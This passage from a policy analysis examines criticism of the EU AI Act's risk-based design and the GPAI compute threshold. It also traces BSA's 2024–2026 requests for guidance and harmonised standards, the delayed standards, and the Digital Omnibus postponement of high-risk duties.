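Ebers concludes that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. In his view, risk-based regulation should weigh benefits against harms, rely on evidence, regulate applications instead of the technology, and keep burdens in proportion to risk. He finds that lawmakers did not explain how they chose the high-risk areas. Because the Act sets those areas in advance instead of assessing each system, it covers some harmless tools and misses risky ones, such as certain AI used in care that does not count as a medical device.

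In the GPAI rules, he mainly criticizes the stricter duties for models with systemic risk. He argues that these models do not fit the Act's own definition of risk, because nobody can calculate the probability of a particular harm from a model with countless possible uses. He adds that a model's danger also depends on its design, training and context, and that smaller models can be just as risky. This supports BSA's objection to "high impact" as a category.

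He also calls the threshold political, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. That explanation is incomplete, since the presidency's draft figure was ten times higher and would have protected both companies better.

Ebers also partly supports the rights groups. He argues that an approach based on degrees of risk protects fundamental rights poorly, because an act either violates a right or does not. He also accepts that risk-based regulation usually needs additional rules, partly because it deals badly with unknown risks. The duties for the most capable models can reasonably count as such rules.

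BSA was right that the GPAI rules depart from the original risk-based approach, but that alone does not make them a mistake. The high-risk rules are roughly risk-based because they apply by category of use, while the basic GPAI duties are not risk-based but are fairly light and help many of BSA's members. The compute threshold is the easiest part to correct, because the Commission can change it or add other benchmarks without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

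## What guidance and standards did they ask for, and what arrived?

In 2024 BSA asked for secondary legislation, guidelines and standards to make the AI Act workable, and asked to help prepare them. The guidance on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models arrived in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties for those models began. The standards for high-risk systems were so late that the EU postponed the duties for those systems, and by October 2026 only one standard had legal effect.

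### What BSA asked for in 2024

The first request came on 2 February 2024, when Quattrocchi said in a statement published by BSA (2024) that there was more work ahead, "including through secondary legislation, guidelines, and standards". Secondary legislation means detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. Quattrocchi is the only speaker in the release, so the worry about the "ambitious timeline" is also his, not Boué's.

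Twelve days later, in a blog post for BSA, Quattrocchi named four subjects for guidance: which kinds of AI count as risky, technical standards for transparency, how to comply with the high-risk duties, and how to divide contractual responsibilities along the value chain. He presented these more as work that the Commission and the AI Office were going to do anyway than as demands, and he didn't say what the guidance should contain. He also wrote that the Act calls for companies to adopt standards, but this is an overstatement because a company may choose another way to comply.

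After Parliament's vote on 13 March, BSA published a shorter statement in which Quattrocchi called for "continued engagement and collaboration between policymakers and stakeholders". He offered BSA's help with secondary legislation and guidelines but did not mention standards.

The most detailed requests came in *The Key to a Successful European Digital Single Market*, a BSA blog post of 4 June 2024 credited to Boué. It appeared two weeks after the Council adopted the AI Act and is the closest thing to a comment by Boué from that time. But it covers the EU's new digital laws as a group and presents the recommendations as BSA's.

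Boué asked for an impact assessment of how these laws interact. He pointed out that the AI Act and the updated cybersecurity laws both require reporting and documentation, and that the AI Act's disclosure rules had to fit the content moderation rules for online platforms. He called secondary legislation and guidelines "key", and wanted "additional support and flexibility" for companies while these were being prepared. He also asked for more staff at the enforcement bodies. Companies that need answers from a regulator have good reason to want it properly staffed. He wanted business software companies to be more involved in preparing laws and secondary legislation, with enough time for expert discussion.

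He praised the AI Act as a successful example of consultation, partly because the Commission had set up an expert group. That praise fits the preparation of the 2021 proposal better than the late negotiations. Six months earlier, BSA and five other associations had complained that nobody had assessed the effects of the new copyright rules.

The June post was part of a series, and Boué returned to it in September, when Ursula von der Leyen was assigning portfolios in the new Commission. In a press release from BSA (2024), he said it was "necessary that these recommendations are considered and acted upon". In the release, BSA asked the Commission to focus on existing laws before considering new ones, but did not name the AI Act.

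None of these five texts uses the term "harmonised standards", although the Act gives such standards a special legal effect. BSA did not say which standards its members needed most, what they should contain or how long before a deadline companies would need them. Boué's June post does not mention standards.

### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act sets its requirements in general terms. It requires the maker of a recruitment tool to control the quality of its data, for example, without saying which tests to run. A harmonised standard supplies the method. The EU has divided its product rules in this way since 1985, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. That reply, the European Commission's FAQ on standards and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the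 Development of Standards* (2025) describe the process:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that says which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft the standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and advise, but don't take part in the drafting.
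3. National members and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard meets the law's requirements and its own request.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the standard now benefits from a presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the company's system breaks the requirements has to prove it.

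The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. These will still leave some decisions to companies. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, acknowledges that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. A standard can set out how the maker of a CV-ranking tool should choose a measure of accuracy, test the tool and justify the result, but the maker must still decide how many errors are acceptable.

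Existing international standards only partly suit the Act because, as the Joint Research Centre explains, they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. A software company might manage the risk that a biased tool damages its reputation and still do little for the applicants the tool wrongly rejects. The Commission asked for a new standard on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management, has different goals and definitions.

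### Why a deadline without standards is a problem

A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to develop its own method and be ready to defend it. If a standard with different tests appears later, the company may have to repeat some of the work or do without the presumption of conformity. Waiting for the standard is also risky, because the duties begin on the date set in the law whether or not the standard is ready.

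Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral. The standards mainly make compliance more efficient by saving companies work and reducing uncertainty.

The EU handled the two main sets of duties differently when the supporting documents were late:

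| Document | First deadline | Arrived | Original start of duties | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for GPAI models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Standard on quality management | April 2025 | July 2026, with legal effect from October 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Other standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Still in development in October 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

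The dates given for high-risk systems apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. AI in products that the EU already regulates has later dates.

### The code and guidelines for GPAI models

The Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 (Wolters Kluwer, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*). Two weeks later, BSA (2024) asked the AI Office to limit copyright compliance to training data under a provider's control and to avoid overly burdensome transparency requirements. It also wanted risk assessments and audits to be "voluntary, proportionate, and aligned with industry practices". Taken literally, the last request conflicts with the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, but BSA may have been objecting only to measures that the draft added.

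On 17 January 2025, BSA and seven other organisations published a joint statement that was not attributed to any individual. They thought the code was going beyond the Act, particularly on copyright (BSA, 2025). They also opposed the proposed AI Liability Directive as an unnecessary extra layer of rules and criticised the "fast-track adoption of secondary legislation".

Less than a year earlier, Quattrocchi had said the Act needed secondary legislation, among other things. The two positions are compatible if BSA wanted rules that explained the Act without adding to it. *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), in which co-signatory Orgalim introduces the text, supports this reading. It describes secondary legislation, and the code in particular, as "an important opportunity to clarify key aspects of the law".

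The complaint about speed is harder to reconcile with BSA's other requests. The signatories objected to "significantly short deadlines", according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. But a longer drafting period would have left companies less time to study the finished code, unless the EU also postponed the duties.

BSA (2025) commented again on the third draft in March. The final code came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. By then Hadrien Valembois, BSA's director of policy for the region, was speaking for the group. In a statement (BSA, 2025), he welcomed better protection for trade secrets, a reference to the copyright exception for text and data mining, and closer alignment with the scope of the Act. He said that other provisions were still "concerning" and asked the Commission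 to "calibrate timing" so that companies could evaluate the code. He also spoke of the code becoming "binding", but the code is voluntary, and only the duties behind it were about to become binding.

The Commission's GPAI guidelines followed on 18 July, 15 days before the duties took effect. They were probably more important to many of BSA's members. On 1 August, BSA said many companies had been unable to tell whether the duties applied to them until the guidelines came out. Valembois criticised guidance that "lands days before a legal deadline, with no grace period". The complaint was fair, but the Commission could not fine GPAI providers until August 2026, so companies had a year to correct mistakes.

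In *And So It Begins*, a BSA blog post of 14 August, Valembois wrote that the guidelines brought valuable clarity, even at short notice. But he called their computing-power threshold "blunt and imperfect" and feared it would cover companies adapting models for narrow, low-risk uses. Ordinary fine-tuning, though, would normally use far less computing power than the threshold for becoming a model provider. BSA's other objection, that the Commission will have to keep updating the threshold, is stronger. Valembois also thought the chapters on copyright and systemic risk were "needlessly burdensome for some providers", and that the template for summarising training data still required too much detail.

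GPAI providers have no harmonised standards to follow. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The code gives providers no presumption of conformity.

### The late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission requested the high-risk standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre reported that the work was slower than expected because committee members found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what they should cover. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

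In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC adopted what it called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. At a committee meeting in Copenhagen the next month, the Commission again stressed that the standards were urgent, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

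The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It covers matters such as governance, documentation and control of the system throughout its life. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the presumption of conformity began only on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal. The maker of a recruitment tool can therefore use a harmonised standard for quality management, but is still waiting for standards on data quality and human oversight.

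By October the EU had changed the deadlines. Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the postponement to the late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

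Whether this is enough depends on the remaining standards. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the others are ready at the end of 2026 and take equally long, makers of recruitment tools will have about eight months to use them before the duties begin. The new dates are fixed, so another long delay would bring back the original problem of duties beginning before the standards are ready.

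The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption that could help software companies. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Business software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for many products.

Some of the guidance that BSA expected in 2024 has arrived or is on its way. The Commission has published examples of which recruitment tools are classified as high-risk. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that the Commission started work in 2025 on a voluntary transparency code for marking AI-generated content. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for compliance guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the duties for recruitment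 tools begin. The Act lets the AI Office recommend model contract terms but does not oblige it to.

Boué's June 2024 requests also have parallels in the Omnibus, which calls for enough permanent expert staff at the AI Office and guidelines by August 2027 on combining the Act's requirements with existing product rules. It also copies into the AI Act a rule from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that lets one set of cybersecurity measures satisfy both laws. There is no evidence that BSA's requests led to any of this, and many other groups had asked for simpler rules.

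After negotiators agreed the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, BSA's Valembois said the deal weakened or reversed many of the Commission's proposals. In *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (BSA, 2026), he counted only the extra time for high-risk systems and an exemption for machinery as true simplifications. He wanted the EU to go further in its planned review of digital rules, the Digital Fitness Check. That review may be the nearest equivalent to the impact assessment Boué requested two years earlier. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) was harsher, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the EU had only gained time.

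### Did industry cause the delay or take advantage of it?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission replied that seven of its officials followed the committee's work, and that CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on how they involved smaller companies and civil society. But it had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

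This makes the accusation difficult to check. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. Knowing who the experts work for is more important because of the decision to let a small group finish the most delayed drafts.

Even if large companies dominate the committee, that would not prove they slowed it down. The Joint Research Centre attributes the delay to the difficulty of reaching consensus, and the experts had to write much of the material from scratch. ANEC, a consumer organisation, also contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and trade unions took part in the Copenhagen meeting. It is unclear how much influence either had.

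There is better evidence that companies used the delay in guidelines and standards to seek a weaker law. Out-Law News reported that in 2025, before the GPAI code was published, a group of business leaders cited the missing guidelines and standards when they asked for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted the time both for companies to prepare and for "further simplification of the new rules". Late standards justify giving companies time to prepare much better than they justify simplifying the rules.

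Quattrocchi raised the timetable and the missing standards in February 2024, over a year before the first deadline for the standards passed, so BSA did not invent the problem to get a postponement. But it welcomed the extra time in 2026 and immediately asked for further simplification. Because of the postponement, people who apply for jobs through high-risk software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.
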